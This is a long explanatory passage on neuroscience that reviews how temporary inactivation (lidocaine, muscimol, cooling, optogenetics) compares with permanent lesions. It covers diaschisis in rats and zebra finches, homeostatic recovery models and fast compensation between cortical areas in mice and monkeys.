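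Lidocaine, which dentists use as a local anaesthetic, blocks the sodium channels that nerve impulses depend on. This also blocks fibres of passage, the axons that run through the area without connecting there. As with surgical lesions, a deficit may therefore come from disrupting the connections of a distant area.

Tehovnik and Sommer (1997), in *Effective spread and timecourse of neural inactivation caused by lidocaine injection*, measured how far and how fast lidocaine works. Over six months, they made 52 injections into the frontal cortex of one awake monkey while recording from neurons 1 or 2 mm from the needle. They counted neurons as shut down when their firing fell to 20% of its earlier rate or less. Seven microlitres shut down neurons in all six tests at 1 mm, but it took 30 microlitres at 2 mm. On average, the neurons shut down within five minutes of the start of the injection and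 were back to 80% of their normal firing within half an hour.

Tehovnik and Sommer suggest estimating the volume V needed to reach a distance r from the formula for a sphere:

V = (4/3)πr³

This gives 4.2 microlitres for 1 mm and 33.5 for 2 mm, but it is a rough guide, and they tested it at only two distances. Doubling the distance therefore takes about eight times as much fluid, and a large volume can itself disturb the tissue. A control injection of 30 microlitres of salt water reduced firing somewhat, though not nearly enough to count as a shutdown. To make the effect last longer, they followed a normal injection with a slow drip, which kept neurons shut down for about an hour.

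Muscimol lasts for hours, and researchers often wait before testing. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons* usually injected 2 microlitres into a monkey's visual cortex over about 20 minutes, waited half an hour, and tested how well the monkey judged glossiness. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* used up to 3.75 microlitres and scanned the monkeys' brains between about 1 and 2.5 hours after the injection. Mice need far less, and *Complementary cortical and thalamic contributions to cell-type-specific striatal activity dynamics during movement* used 25 nanolitres, one fortieth of a microlitre.

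The main difficulty with muscimol is knowing how far it has spread. *Cortico-Cortical Interactions Influence Binocularity of the Primary Visual Cortex of Adult Mice* cites measurements with radioactive muscimol, which spread up to 3 mm depending on dose, concentration and time. In the same paper, the part of a mouse's primary visual cortex that responded to the opposite eye was only 1.4 mm wide. A dose that stays within a monkey's visual cortex could spread across several areas in a mouse.

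The silenced volume also changes during the experiment as muscimol diffuses and the tissue breaks it down. For this reason, Cooke and colleagues argue that cooling is faster and easier to repeat, and they refer readers to Stephen Lomber's 1999 comparison of the two methods. Experimenters can keep the temperature constant throughout the test, but they can't remove a drug after injecting it.

### What reversibility allows

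After a permanent lesion, experimenters can't test the same animal again with the area working. If its performance gets worse, they need other animals to show that the surgery, the passage of time or a loss of motivation did not cause the decline. After temporary inactivation, they can test the same animal again once the area has recovered. If performance falls during inactivation and returns afterwards, a gradual loss of motivation is an unlikely explanation.

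In *Meta-adaptation in the auditory midbrain under cortical influence*, researchers played sounds to animals and recorded from neurons in the midbrain while the auditory cortex on both sides was warm, then cold, and in some cases warm again. Each stage lasted about ten minutes. Hearing the same sounds for so long could itself change the responses, so for 29 of the neurons, the researchers stopped the sounds while the temperature was changing and restarted them once it was steady.

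With drugs, the comparison usually takes longer. The monkey judging glossiness was tested before the injection, then half an hour and 18 hours after it. In *Mouse visual cortex areas represent perceptual and semantic features*, three trained mice received muscimol and salt water in each of three visual areas on different days, with a day of ordinary training between sessions. In a separate test, five other mice received muscimol and a control treatment on consecutive days, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. They also recorded from neurons during the task to check that the cortex was silent.

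Experimenters can also silence several areas in different combinations. Surgeons have implanted as many as six cryoloops in a single cat, and since each loop can be on or off, this gives 63 combinations in which at least one area is silent. Testing all of these with lesions would require 63 groups of animals, and differences between the groups would make the results harder to compare. Cooling also let researchers show that after silencing one area abolished orienting in cats, silencing a second restored it.

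Implanted devices can work for a long time. Cooke and colleagues cooled the cortex of animals in the weeks and months after implanting their device and found no damage under the microscope. But even an undamaged brain may still adapt to repeated silencing. In *Deficits in decision making*, monkeys made biased decisions after one area was silenced, but the bias faded both within a session and across sessions. An animal that has learned to cope with silencing is no longer a perfect control for itself, so the order of the sessions matters.

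Light gives even finer control over timing and can silence an area for anything from milliseconds to minutes. De, El-Shamayleh and Horwitz (2020), in *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation*, used a virus to make inhibitory neurons in monkeys' visual cortex sensitive to light. A 300-millisecond pulse made these neurons suppress their neighbours, and half of the suppressed sites recovered within about 100 milliseconds of the light going off. The researchers could therefore mix silenced and normal trials at random, which leaves the monkey little time to change its strategy between trials.

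### Too short for slow adjustment

Temporary silencing is usually too brief to show whether an animal would recover a behaviour after a few days without the area. In *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning*, Bray, Clarke and colleagues argue for permanent lesions on this basis, since only a sustained loss can show how the brain adapts over days to months.

Even among acute experiments, the length of the silence may make a difference. In the songbirds that Otchy and colleagues studied, activity downstream of a lesion recovered with a time constant τ of about 3.4 hours. The fraction recovered after a time t is

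1 − e^(−t/τ)

At that rate, an area that had lost its input would regain about 5% of its lost activity during ten minutes of cooling, about 14% during half an hour of lidocaine, and about half during two and a half hours of muscimol. These percentages are only approximate, and other circuits and species may recover at quite different rates. Still, a test late in a muscimol session could find a milder disturbance than a test during brief cooling would, or none at all.

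Inactivation can also last much longer than this. Smith, Parsons and colleagues (2004) placed implants that slowly released muscimol over the primary auditory cortex of ferrets. The implants supplied a fairly steady dose for more than five months, and the drug spread no more than 1 mm. This method gives the rest of the brain months to adjust without destroying the area, so researchers can study the effects of a long loss of activity separately from those of tissue death.

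## Why can a temporary shutdown abolish a skill that permanent damage spares?

Otchy and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of silencing and lesions in their rats and songbirds to an off-target effect that fades. Both methods suddenly deprive circuits elsewhere in the brain of their usual input, which makes those circuits fail, but after a lesion the circuits have days to adjust before the researchers test the animal. The evidence for this explanation is much more complete in the songbirds than in the rats.

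### A skill that rats keep without motor cortex

The rat experiments built on earlier work in the same Harvard laboratory, led by the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to make precisely timed movements that did not require dexterity. A thirsty rat had to press a lever, wait 700 milliseconds and press it again to get water. The researchers at first rewarded a wide range of intervals, then gradually narrowed it (Harvard Gazette, *Creatures of habit*, 2015). Learning took 10,000 to 15,000 trials.

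Ölveczky doubts that the rats knew the task was about time. Each rat found a sequence of movements that happened to fill the gap, such as scratching the wall, and then repeated it almost identically in every trial. So after surgery, the researchers could check whether a rat still had its own routine as well as whether it still earned water.

The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex on both sides of the brain. On their first day back in training, the rats made the same movements as before. Only one of 11 rats showed a significant effect of the lesions, according to slides from a talk by Ölveczky (2015), *Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*.

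Rats whose motor cortex was lesioned before training, however, never mastered the task. Ölveczky's slides compare 11 of these rats with 15 intact ones. The lesioned rats pressed the lever normally at first, but their timing stayed erratic through months of training. Ölveczky therefore describes motor cortex as a tutor that helps circuits deeper in the brain learn the routine, which those circuits can later produce on their own.

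*Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* helps identify these deeper circuits. It used the same task to study the striatum, a deep structure involved in learning and controlling movement. Rats with damage to its outer part had not mastered the task after 30,000 trials. In trained rats, silencing the pathway from motor cortex to the striatum had no effect, but silencing the one from the thalamus disrupted the skill.

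Some skills do depend on motor cortex. Kawai (2014) reports in a doctoral dissertation, *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production of learned motor sequences*, that lesions impaired rats trained to make precise movements with a joystick. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) distinguish a single heavily practised sequence from sequences that a rat must change in response to cues, in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*. People also depend on motor cortex far more than rats do. According to *A robust role for motor cortex*, damage to it usually causes permanent weakness and loss of muscle control in humans.

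### Silencing the same area

Otchy and colleagues injected only 100 nanolitres of muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats that had already mastered the task. They targeted the forepaw area on the opposite side of the brain from the paw each rat used most. Testing began an hour and a half later and lasted just ten minutes, to give the rats little chance to find a way around the problem.

The researchers counted a trial as successful if the interval was within 20% of its target (560 to 840 milliseconds for a 700-millisecond target). Under muscimol, the success rate fell sharply and the rats' paws no longer followed their usual paths. Salt water injected on alternate days had no effect, so the handling and light anaesthesia did not cause the decline. Two rats also received two to four times as much muscimol, and at those doses they made only a few single presses and earned no water.

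The drug probably did not abolish the skill by reaching more tissue than the lesions destroyed. Other researchers had injected ten times the volume, at lower concentrations, and found that it affected 4 to 14 cubic millimetres of tissue. The lesions that spared the skill were larger than 23 cubic millimetres and were on both sides of the brain, while the drug was on only one.

The most direct comparison comes from one rat. It did so badly on the usual dose that the researchers cut the concentration to one twenty-fifth to get enough presses to analyse, and even then its performance suffered. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Ölveczky then accidentally damaged this rat's motor cortex during an injection, so he decided to destroy the area with a toxin and see what happened. When the rat returned to the lever ten days later,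 it could still do the task.

This matters because the rest of the comparison is between different groups of rats. From those groups alone, we might suspect that the drugged rats happened to rely more on motor cortex than the lesioned ones. This rat had been unusually sensitive to the drug and still managed without the area, which is evidence against that explanation, though from only one animal.

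In five more rats, the researchers used light to make neurons in motor cortex fire. They switched the light on at the first press in about 30% of trials and compared these with the other trials in the same sessions. One second of light clearly impaired performance. Three of the rats also received 50-millisecond pulses, which impaired performance too, but less.

Neither pulse made a resting rat move visibly, so the light was probably not just jerking the paw, though it might have deflected a paw that was already moving. The result suggests that abnormal activity in motor cortex can disrupt the skill as effectively as silencing it, which would make sense if circuits elsewhere produce the skill but are sensitive to input from motor cortex.

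In the rats, however, this is still an inference. Nobody recorded from the deeper circuits while motor cortex was silent. Nobody tested the rats during the first few days after a lesion either, so we don't know whether they would have failed then.

### Could the animals have relearned the skill?

The usual explanation for recovery after a lesion is practice. This explanation is hard to rule out for basic abilities such as seeing or walking, because an animal practises them whenever it is awake. Otchy and colleagues chose the lever task and birdsong partly because an animal can go days without performing either.

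The lesioned rats had no practice at the task between surgery and their first test. If they had lost the routine, they would have had to relearn it by trial and error, which had originally taken thousands of trials. They would also have had little reason to settle on the same odd movements. Besides, rats that lost motor cortex before training could not master the task at all.

Kawai's dissertation slightly complicates that last argument, because rats that had experience with the task before their lesions could still learn to adjust the timing of their movements afterwards. So a rat without motor cortex can modify an old routine, even if it cannot learn a new one. But modifying a routine also takes practice, and the rats in that argument had no practice.

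A simpler explanation is that the circuits that had been producing the routine all along were briefly disturbed and then recovered. Even without practice, another area might conceivably have taken over during those days through changes that don't depend on experience, but it would already have needed a record of each rat's quirks to reproduce them on the first attempt.

### A song without Nif

To see such a disturbance directly, the researchers then studied zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better understood. An adult male sings one learned courtship song, a short, fixed sequence of syllables called a motif. He needs a brain area called HVC to sing it, and HVC receives excitatory input from a much smaller area called Nif.

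Nif matters more while a bird is learning. *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables* cites evidence that silencing nif in young birds eliminates the structure emerging in their song, while destroying it in adults has little effect. In this respect, nif resembles motor cortex in the lever task.

Otchy and colleagues confirmed the adult result by destroying Nif on both sides in five birds. The birds started singing again two days after surgery, and their songs sounded much as they had before.

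Five other birds received muscimol in Nif instead. They typically sang within 20 minutes of the injection, but their songs had lost their structure and resembled subsong, the variable babbling of a young bird that has just begun to learn. Syllable lengths were distributed much as they are in adults that have lost HVC itself, which suggested that HVC had stopped working properly.

The drug probably did not disrupt song by leaking from Nif into nearby HVC. When the researchers injected the same amount 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres above Nif, at a point closer to HVC, song stayed normal. In two birds they injected only a third of the dose into Nif, and song broke down just as badly, in one case within three minutes.

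Earlier, other researchers tried to silence Nif in adult finches and saw no obvious effect on song. Otchy and colleagues, whose own injections into Nif all disrupted song, regard that result as tentative because of doubts about how much drug the birds received. They may be right, but nobody has fully explained the disagreement.

### What happens in HVC

Surgery keeps a finch quiet for a day or two, so the researchers implanted the electrodes before making the lesion. In 11 birds, they placed one in Nif and others in HVC on the same side, then let the birds recover. Later, while a bird was singing, they destroyed the tissue around the Nif electrode by passing a current through it for 30 to 40 seconds. The bird stopped singing at once, but the HVC electrodes kept recording.

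The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in only four of the birds, and most of the analysis is based on those four. The time constant of 3.4 ± 1.5 hours for the return of spontaneous activity (activity while a bird is not singing) is an average over them.

The birds sang again after an average of 1.3 hours. At the average rate of recovery, only about a third of the lost activity would have returned by then. Some of these early songs were unrecognisable and others stopped partway through. They were still better than the songs of birds with Nif silenced on both sides, probably because each side of the brain helps control song and the left side was intact.

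Even when a song resembled the old one, the pattern of activity in HVC was strikingly different. The measurements returned to normal at different times:

| Measurement after losing Nif on one side | Time until it no longer differed clearly from normal |
|---|---|
| Proportion of motifs completed | The day after the lesion |
| Length and noisiness of syllables | Second day |
| Pattern of HVC activity during song | Third day |
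| Strength of HVC activity during song | Third day |
| Speed of song | More than four days |

The researchers' claim of "full recovery" is a little too strong. After lesions on both sides, song was still slower than normal on the seventh day, when the measurements ended. With so few birds, small remaining differences could also easily have been missed.

The table also suggests that a normal amount of firing is not enough to restore the song. At the average rate of recovery, HVC would have regained about 97% of its lost spontaneous activity within 12 hours, yet the song needed longer. Neurons in HVC have to fire at the right moments, and that part of the recovery was slower.

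The strength and pattern of HVC activity during song also seemed to recover at different times of day. The researchers compared the first and last 25 motifs of each day and found that the strength increased over the day, while the pattern moved closer to the original mainly overnight. They connect this with a theory that the brain strengthens connections during waking and scales them back during sleep. The difference in timing may be less clear than this suggests, because the data come from four birds over two nights and the daytime improvement in the pattern only just missed statistical significance (P = 0.053).

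These four birds sang while recovering, so practice could have helped them. The overnight improvement suggests that practice wasn't the whole explanation, although sleep might have consolidated the day's practice. The five birds that lost Nif on both sides are better evidence, because most of their song had already recovered the first time they sang after losing it.

Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the electric current destroyed, the weaker HVC activity became during song (correlation −0.87) and the less it resembled the old pattern (−0.91). Direct harm to HVC from the current would not explain this, because it should have changed HVC just as much in the birds whose Nif largely survived.

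The study tracked diaschisis almost hour by hour, measuring the damaged area, the affected area and behaviour in the same animals. Giulio Tononi, who was not involved in the work, told Williams in *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that one could have suspected such distant effects, but nobody had shown them so explicitly.

### The chain model

Otchy and colleagues built a computer model of HVC to work out how it might recover. The model has 1,200 neurons arranged in a chain of 80 groups of 15. Every neuron in one group excites every neuron in the next, so a burst of firing in the first group travels down the chain. Each moment of the song corresponds to a different group. All the neurons also receive a varying input from Nif.

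An example with invented numbers shows why losing Nif is so disruptive. Suppose a neuron needs 10 units of input to fire. It gets 8 from the previous group and 3 from Nif, so it fires. Without Nif, it gets only 8 and stays silent.

The failure then spreads. If 3 of the 15 neurons in a group stay silent, each neuron in the next group receives 12/15 of its usual 8 units from the chain, or 6.4. More of those neurons fail, the group after that receives even less, and soon the song stops. Neurons that only just receive enough input take longer to fire, so any song that reaches the end is slower.

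Now suppose that each time the neuron fails to fire, its threshold falls by 0.1 units. After 20 failures it needs only 8 units, which the chain can supply by itself, and the neuron fires again. This is homeostatic regulation, and it requires no information about the song. The order of the syllables is stored in the connections between groups, which losing Nif does not change, so the old song returns once enough neurons can fire.

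In the real model, the voltage V of each neuron follows

C dV/dt = −g(V − V₀) + I_chain + I_Nif + noise

Here C is the neuron's capacity to store charge, g is how easily current leaks out of it, and V₀ is −60 millivolts, the level V returns to without input. The two I terms are the currents from the chain and from Nif. The neuron fires when V reaches −50 millivolts.

The average current from Nif is 97 nanoamperes per square centimetre and g is 0.1 millisiemens per square centimetre. Dividing the current by g gives a rise of about 1 millivolt, a tenth of the distance from −60 to −50 millivolts. Losing even this small input made many simulated songs slow down or stop early.

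Each time a neuron stayed silent throughout a simulated song, its threshold fell by one microvolt, a thousandth of a millivolt, so making up for the average loss would take roughly a thousand silent runs. If a neuron fired too much, its threshold rose, which kept the chain from becoming overexcited. Over several thousand runs, the songs returned to nearly their old length and again reached the end.

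After losing Nif on one side, real birds showed the same two faults. They broke off more of their songs on the first day and sang more slowly for several days. This match is encouraging, but it isn't a very demanding test of the model, because the researchers had chosen its settings to approximate their experiments.

Two other adjustments restored the song in the model about as well as a lower threshold did. In one, silent neurons leaked less current, so the same input raised their voltage further. In the other, the connections onto silent neurons became stronger. We therefore can't tell from the model which adjustment a finch uses.

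The model also differs from the birds in that its neurons adjust only after an attempted song, whereas the birds that lost Nif on both sides improved while they were silent. If homeostatic regulation restored their songs, it must have responded to something other than attempted songs, perhaps spontaneous activity or activity during sleep.

### Is homeostatic regulation the right explanation?

Alternatively, HVC's other inputs might make up for the loss of Nif. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, tested this by destroying Nif and two other forebrain areas that excite HVC, on both sides of the brain in the same birds. Song got worse but quickly recovered, so recovery from the loss of Nif doesn't depend on those two areas.

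These birds still had input to HVC from the thalamus. In separate experiments, Trusel and colleagues silenced this input while birds were singing. The birds finished the motif they had begun but had trouble starting another. HVC therefore seems able to complete a motif by itself once something has started it, as in the chain model.

The chain is probably more complicated than the one Otchy and colleagues simulated. Trusel and colleagues found that HVC's two main types of excitatory neuron connect mostly with each other and only sparsely within their own type. In their newer model, inhibition follows close behind the travelling activity and drives it forwards. Nobody has shown that adjusting thresholds would repair this version in the same way.

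Evidence that song can recover without practice has become stronger since 2015. Bo Wang, Zsofia Torok, Alison Duffy and colleagues genetically disrupted most of the excitatory neurons in a song area of adult birds (*Unsupervised restoration of a complex learned behavior after large-scale neuronal perturbation*). Song deteriorated severely but returned fully within two weeks. It improved substantially even in birds they had prevented from singing.

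They also found that the neurons they had not manipulated were receiving more excitatory input than before. Homeostatic regulation should produce this kind of change, and the finding is more direct evidence than a model. But these neurons were in the damaged area itself, so the experiment does not show that the same thing happens in an intact area that has lost input from elsewhere.

In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers used an injection to permanently mute inhibitory neurons in HVC. Song was unrecognisable by ten days after the injection but later recovered, although activity in the circuit had only partly returned to normal. A bird can evidently produce its old song with a different pattern of activity. This weakens the case that the birds studied by Otchy and colleagues sang normally again because HVC had regained its old pattern,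 even though their song and HVC activity recovered at around the same time.

Homeostatic recovery has precedents in simpler animals. Otchy and colleagues point to crustaceans, in which a small network that produces a rhythm falls silent after losing its usual input and later starts up again. For the finches, they say only that their results are consistent with homeostatic regulation and that they cannot exclude other mechanisms, which seems right. A stronger test would be to destroy Nif and then stop neurons in HVC from adjusting their excitability. If homeostatic regulation restores the song, those birds should continue to sing badly.

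## How fast can the rest of the brain make up for a silenced area?

The finches that Otchy and colleagues studied took hours or days to recover their song. A test lasting a few minutes would largely avoid compensation this slow. But in mice and monkeys, researchers have found compensation within a single trial, sometimes while the area was still silent.

A behaviour could recover this quickly in several ways. Existing connections between areas may already correct errors, so that a signal lost in one area is restored from another. The animal may change how it weighs evidence, for example by relying less on a signal that has become misleading. Or synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass on signals, may become stronger or weaker. The last two explanations overlap, because if the animal still weighs evidence in the new way the next day, its brain must have stored that change, probably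 in synapses.

### A plan that returns within two seconds

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, briefly silenced the premotor cortex of mice that were preparing to move. Neurons in this area fire differently depending on which movement the mouse is about to make. After the researchers silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the movement planned in that trial.

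It did not recover in this way when the researchers silenced both hemispheres, so the missing information must normally come from the other side. They also cut the corpus callosum in some mice and found that each hemisphere could maintain a plan by itself. The two sides therefore hold redundant copies of the plan, and each can restore the other's.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres while silencing one. Their mice used their whiskers to feel whether a pole was towards the front or the back, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked left or right to report its position. Silencing one side during the wait only reduced correct choices from 83.9% to 77.3%, across 79 sessions with 27 mice. By the end of the wait, the difference in firing between the two kinds of trial had recovered to 2.24 spikes per second, compared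 with 2.87 normally.

The mice had to rely on memory during the wait, so they could not have recovered the answer by weighing the touch differently. They could not have learned it from a reward either, because the activity returned before they licked. Some synapses change strength in a fraction of a second, but the silenced side would have needed information about which way to lick. The simplest explanation is that existing connections corrected the activity.

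The other hemisphere may not be the only source of that information. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, researchers disrupted planning activity in the same premotor area by activating Purkinje cells in the cerebellum. The activity returned quickly, even when they did this on both sides. They suggest that other parts of the cortex, or deeper structures, had kept the information.

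### Two modules that correct each other

Fixed connections can restore a lost signal, as this example with invented numbers shows. Modules A and B each store a choice as a number, with 10 meaning "lick right" and −10 meaning "lick left". At each step, each module moves halfway towards the other's value. If A drifts from 10 to 8 while B is at 10, both are at 9 one step later, so they agree again and the choice is still clear.

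Now suppose an experimenter holds A at 0 for three steps. B moves halfway to 0 at each step, from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. By the time the experimenter releases A, both modules have almost lost the choice, because the connections that correct small errors have also spread A's large error to B.

This problem disappears if any module with a strong signal, above 8 or below −8, keeps its value regardless of the other module. B then stays at 10 while A is silent, and A climbs from 0 to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 after its release. If the experimenter holds both modules at 0, both stay there after release because neither has a choice to pass on. If the experimenter cuts the connection instead, an undisturbed module still keeps its value. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in mice.

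The connection strengths never change in this example. A trained language model's connection strengths also stay fixed during self-repair, when later parts of the network offset the removal of an earlier part.

Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of gating in their recordings, using the equation

x(t + 1) = αx(t) + βy(t)

Here x and y are the strengths of the choice signal in the two hemispheres. α describes how much of a hemisphere's own signal carries over to the next moment, and β describes how strongly the other hemisphere influences it. The researchers let β depend on whether x was weak or strong. In trials without silencing, the other hemisphere had less influence when x was strong.

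They then tested this by silencing one side late in the wait. The choice signal on the other side was disrupted more if it had already been weak, as the gating explanation predicts, but the evidence was modest (p < 0.05, one-tailed test).

Some mice did not have independent copies of the choice signal in the two hemispheres. In some sessions, silencing the left hemisphere also abolished the signal in the right, and neither side recovered by the end of the wait. Silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. In mice that used their left whiskers, the right hemisphere tended to dominate. An experimenter could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same area of cortex depending on which whiskers the mice had learned to use.

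Chen and colleagues also trained artificial networks with two modules to do the task. Some could recover when one module was silenced, even though neither had been silenced during training. Recovery required certain features, including connections that started out weaker between the modules than within them. The ability to recover can evidently develop as a by-product of learning a task.

Fast correction may also happen within a single area. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, propose that it depends on a close balance between excitation and inhibition. When some neurons fall silent, the others lose the inhibition they received from them and fire more. This immediately makes up for some of the lost signal, without any change in the synapses. It stops working when the loss is large enough to upset the balance.

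### A bias that fades while the neurons stay suppressed

In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) tested two monkeys on judging whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. The difficulty depended on the motion's coherence, the percentage of dots moving together. The middle temporal area (MT) contains clusters of neurons, and the neurons in each cluster respond most to motion in one direction.

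The researchers used a virus to add a pump to neurons in MT. Under red light, the pump moves negatively charged chloride ions into a neuron, making it harder for the neuron to fire. The light worked up to about half a millimetre from the fibre. The light came on with the dots in a random half of trials.

Suppressing a cluster of neurons made the monkeys choose its preferred direction less often. The effect was small, and it was not reliable in most individual sessions. In the ten longest sessions combined, suppression during the first 500 trials had about the same effect as shifting the coherence by 3.5 percentage points against the preferred direction. Later in the sessions, the effect was equivalent to a shift of 0.7 points, which was not clearly different from zero. The neurons had not recovered by then, since the light reduced their firing by 28% in the early trials and by 40% in the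 later ones.

Even in the first 500 trials, the bias depended on how long the dots were on the screen. It was 4.7 points in short trials but only 0.6 in trials longer than about 350 milliseconds. The durations varied at random, so the monkeys could not have known at the start whether a trial would be long. The light also suppressed early activity equally in short and long trials. The correction must therefore have happened during the trial.

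A correction this fast probably relies on existing connections, perhaps from other neurons in MT or from neighbouring visual areas. But those connections alone don't explain why the bias later disappeared from short trials too. If the brain had returned to the same state after each trial, the monkeys should have been as biased on trial 600 as on trial 6, so some change must have lasted from one trial to the next.

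Fetsch and colleagues suggest that the effect disappeared because the areas that use MT's signals to make the decision gave those signals less weight. The monkeys could not have removed the effect by favouring the neglected direction on every trial alone, because this would have shifted their choices by about the same amount with the light on and off, leaving the difference intact.

Reward doesn't easily explain why the monkeys would ignore the suppressed neurons. They earned about 4% more reward in trials with the light than without it, because the bias was small and their judgements had become slightly more sensitive. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that other areas detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and switch to other sources of evidence. At first the switch takes a few hundred milliseconds, but with repetition it happens from the start of the trial.

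In an earlier experiment with one of these monkeys, the researchers instead excited neurons with electric current, and the resulting bias remained stable throughout the session. The brain may detect missing activity more easily than a false signal, but we can't tell from this comparison because the two experiments also used different methods. The researchers didn't measure synapses either, so we don't know whether changes there caused the bias from silencing to fade.

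### Learning to decide without parietal cortex

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in one hemisphere in each of four monkeys. Neurons in this part of the parietal cortex reflect a decision as the evidence for it builds up. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the researchers used a virus to add an artificial receptor to the neurons, so that a drug injected under the skin could suppress them. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two spots had appeared first. All four answered by looking at a target on the left or right.

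At first, the monkeys tended to avoid the target on the side opposite the silenced area. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they got about 60% of trials right when that target was correct, compared with 80–100% for the other target. The bias faded gradually and was nearly gone by trial 500.

Across sessions, the initial bias also weakened in the three monkeys that received muscimol, even though they had at least three days without any task after each inactivation. The fourth monkey did not show this trend, but the researchers varied its dose between sessions, which may have hidden a similar weakening.

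The neurons stayed suppressed throughout each session. At the end, the researchers offered two of the monkeys fruit on both sides at once. Both monkeys still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side, so they had overcome the bias in the task they were practising but not in general.

The monkeys' improvement looks more like learning than automatic correction. Testing in the muscimol sessions began at least an hour after the infusion started, which should have been long enough for existing connections to correct the error. Yet the monkeys were still biased at first and improved gradually as they practised. The researchers had no comparison group that waited equally long without practising, so some of the improvement may have come with time alone.

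The monkeys may have learned to favour the neglected target. Muscimol was present in every trial after the injection, unlike the light in the MT experiment, so this strategy could have removed the bias without any other area taking over LIP's function. The strategy would have to be flexible, because the researchers went ahead with two of the monkeys only on days when those animals showed little bias before the injection.

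Jeurissen and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism, but they suggest that other parts of LIP, the LIP in the other hemisphere or frontal areas with similar neurons may have compensated. Whichever explanation is right, an improvement that lasts through several days without practice requires some form of memory. Synapses probably changed, though the researchers did not measure this.

The fading bias may also explain why two earlier studies of LIP inactivation found little or no effect on decisions. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as those studies did and analysed the first 100 trials separately. After the smaller injections in the earlier studies, the surviving neurons could have compensated faster, and averaging over a whole session would have diluted any early bias. The earlier tasks also differed in other ways that could explain the results.

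### Recording elsewhere during silencing

Researchers need to record from other areas while one is silent to find out which of them compensate. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes two brain-scanning studies of monkeys with muscimol in LIP. Wilke and colleagues found extra activity in several areas of both hemispheres when monkeys chose the target on the affected side despite their bias. Balan and colleagues found rapid increases in areas involved in attention, also in both hemispheres. These increases may be compensation, but they could also be diaschisis if LIP normally inhibits some of those areas.

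Javadzadeh, Schimel and colleagues recorded from two visual areas in seven mice while silencing one of them for 150 milliseconds at a time (*Dynamic consensus-building between neocortical areas via long-range connections*, 2024). They fitted circuit models to the recordings and concluded that excitation between the two areas prolongs activity that is consistent between them and shortens activity that is not.

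A much simpler model shows why. Let x and y be the activity in two areas. Each fades with time constant τ and excites the other with strength w, which is less than 1:

τ dx/dt = −x + wy

τ dy/dt = −y + wx

Adding the equations shows that the shared activity, x + y, fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − w), and subtracting them shows that the difference, x − y, fades with a time constant of τ/(1 + w). If τ is 20 milliseconds and w is 0.8, these are 100 and about 11 milliseconds. After the silencing of one area ends, the two areas' activity therefore becomes similar again long before their shared signal disappears.

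The fitted models include inhibitory neurons and many more connections. Their predictions of how silencing would change other neurons' firing were only moderately accurate, with an average correlation of 0.34 with the recordings. The study supports the idea that connected areas pull each other towards a shared state, but it doesn't show that this preserves a mouse's behaviour when one area is silenced.

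Other areas don't always make up for a silenced one. In *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation*, researchers imaged activity across the cortex while silencing one area at a time in mice that licked in response to a whisker touch. Silencing the whisker sensory area reduced activity widely, while silencing the whisker motor area mainly reduced activity in motor areas and left the sensory response intact. In both cases, the mice became much less likely to lick.

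### Which forms of compensation need learning?

Fast correction may depend on learning before the loss, though it doesn't require learning afterward. In *Emergence of robust persistent activity in premotor cortex across learning*, Wang, Abe and colleagues (2025) followed the same premotor neurons in one hemisphere for weeks as mice learned a memory task, and occasionally disturbed the other hemisphere with light. The light easily disrupted the choice signal early in training, but less and less as the mice became experts. Repeated exposure to the light may have helped, though the artificial networks that Chen and colleagues trained became robust without such experience.

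Compensation that builds up over days is more clearly learned. Sato, Itokazu and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, trained mice to move their eyes towards a light. In some trials, they silenced a frontal area in one hemisphere for a second. On the first day, the mice moved their eyes towards the opposite side within that second in 7.1% of silenced trials and 40.4% of normal ones. After about six days, the figures were 44.5% and 52.7%.

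Over the same period, neurons in the other hemisphere changed which direction they preferred. Before the silencing began, 78 of the recorded neurons preferred movements towards the opposite side of the body and 18 preferred movements towards their own side. Afterwards, 40 preferred the opposite side and 69 preferred their own. Mice that had the same additional training without silencing did not show this shift.

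When the researchers silenced both hemispheres in recovered mice, the deficit returned. The other hemisphere had therefore become essential for a movement that had mainly depended on the originally silenced side. This is close to vicariation, although some neurons in the other hemisphere had preferred that direction of movement from the start. The change probably involved synapses, but the researchers measured neuronal activity, not synaptic strength.

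The clearest sign of learning is improvement that carries over from one silenced trial or session to the next. The premotor plan returned within a single trial, so its recovery doesn't require new learning. The improvements in the parietal and eye-movement experiments lasted for days, so they almost certainly required learning. In MT, the correction within a trial may not require learning, but the gradual loss of the bias in short trials requires some lasting change, even if reward didn't drive it.

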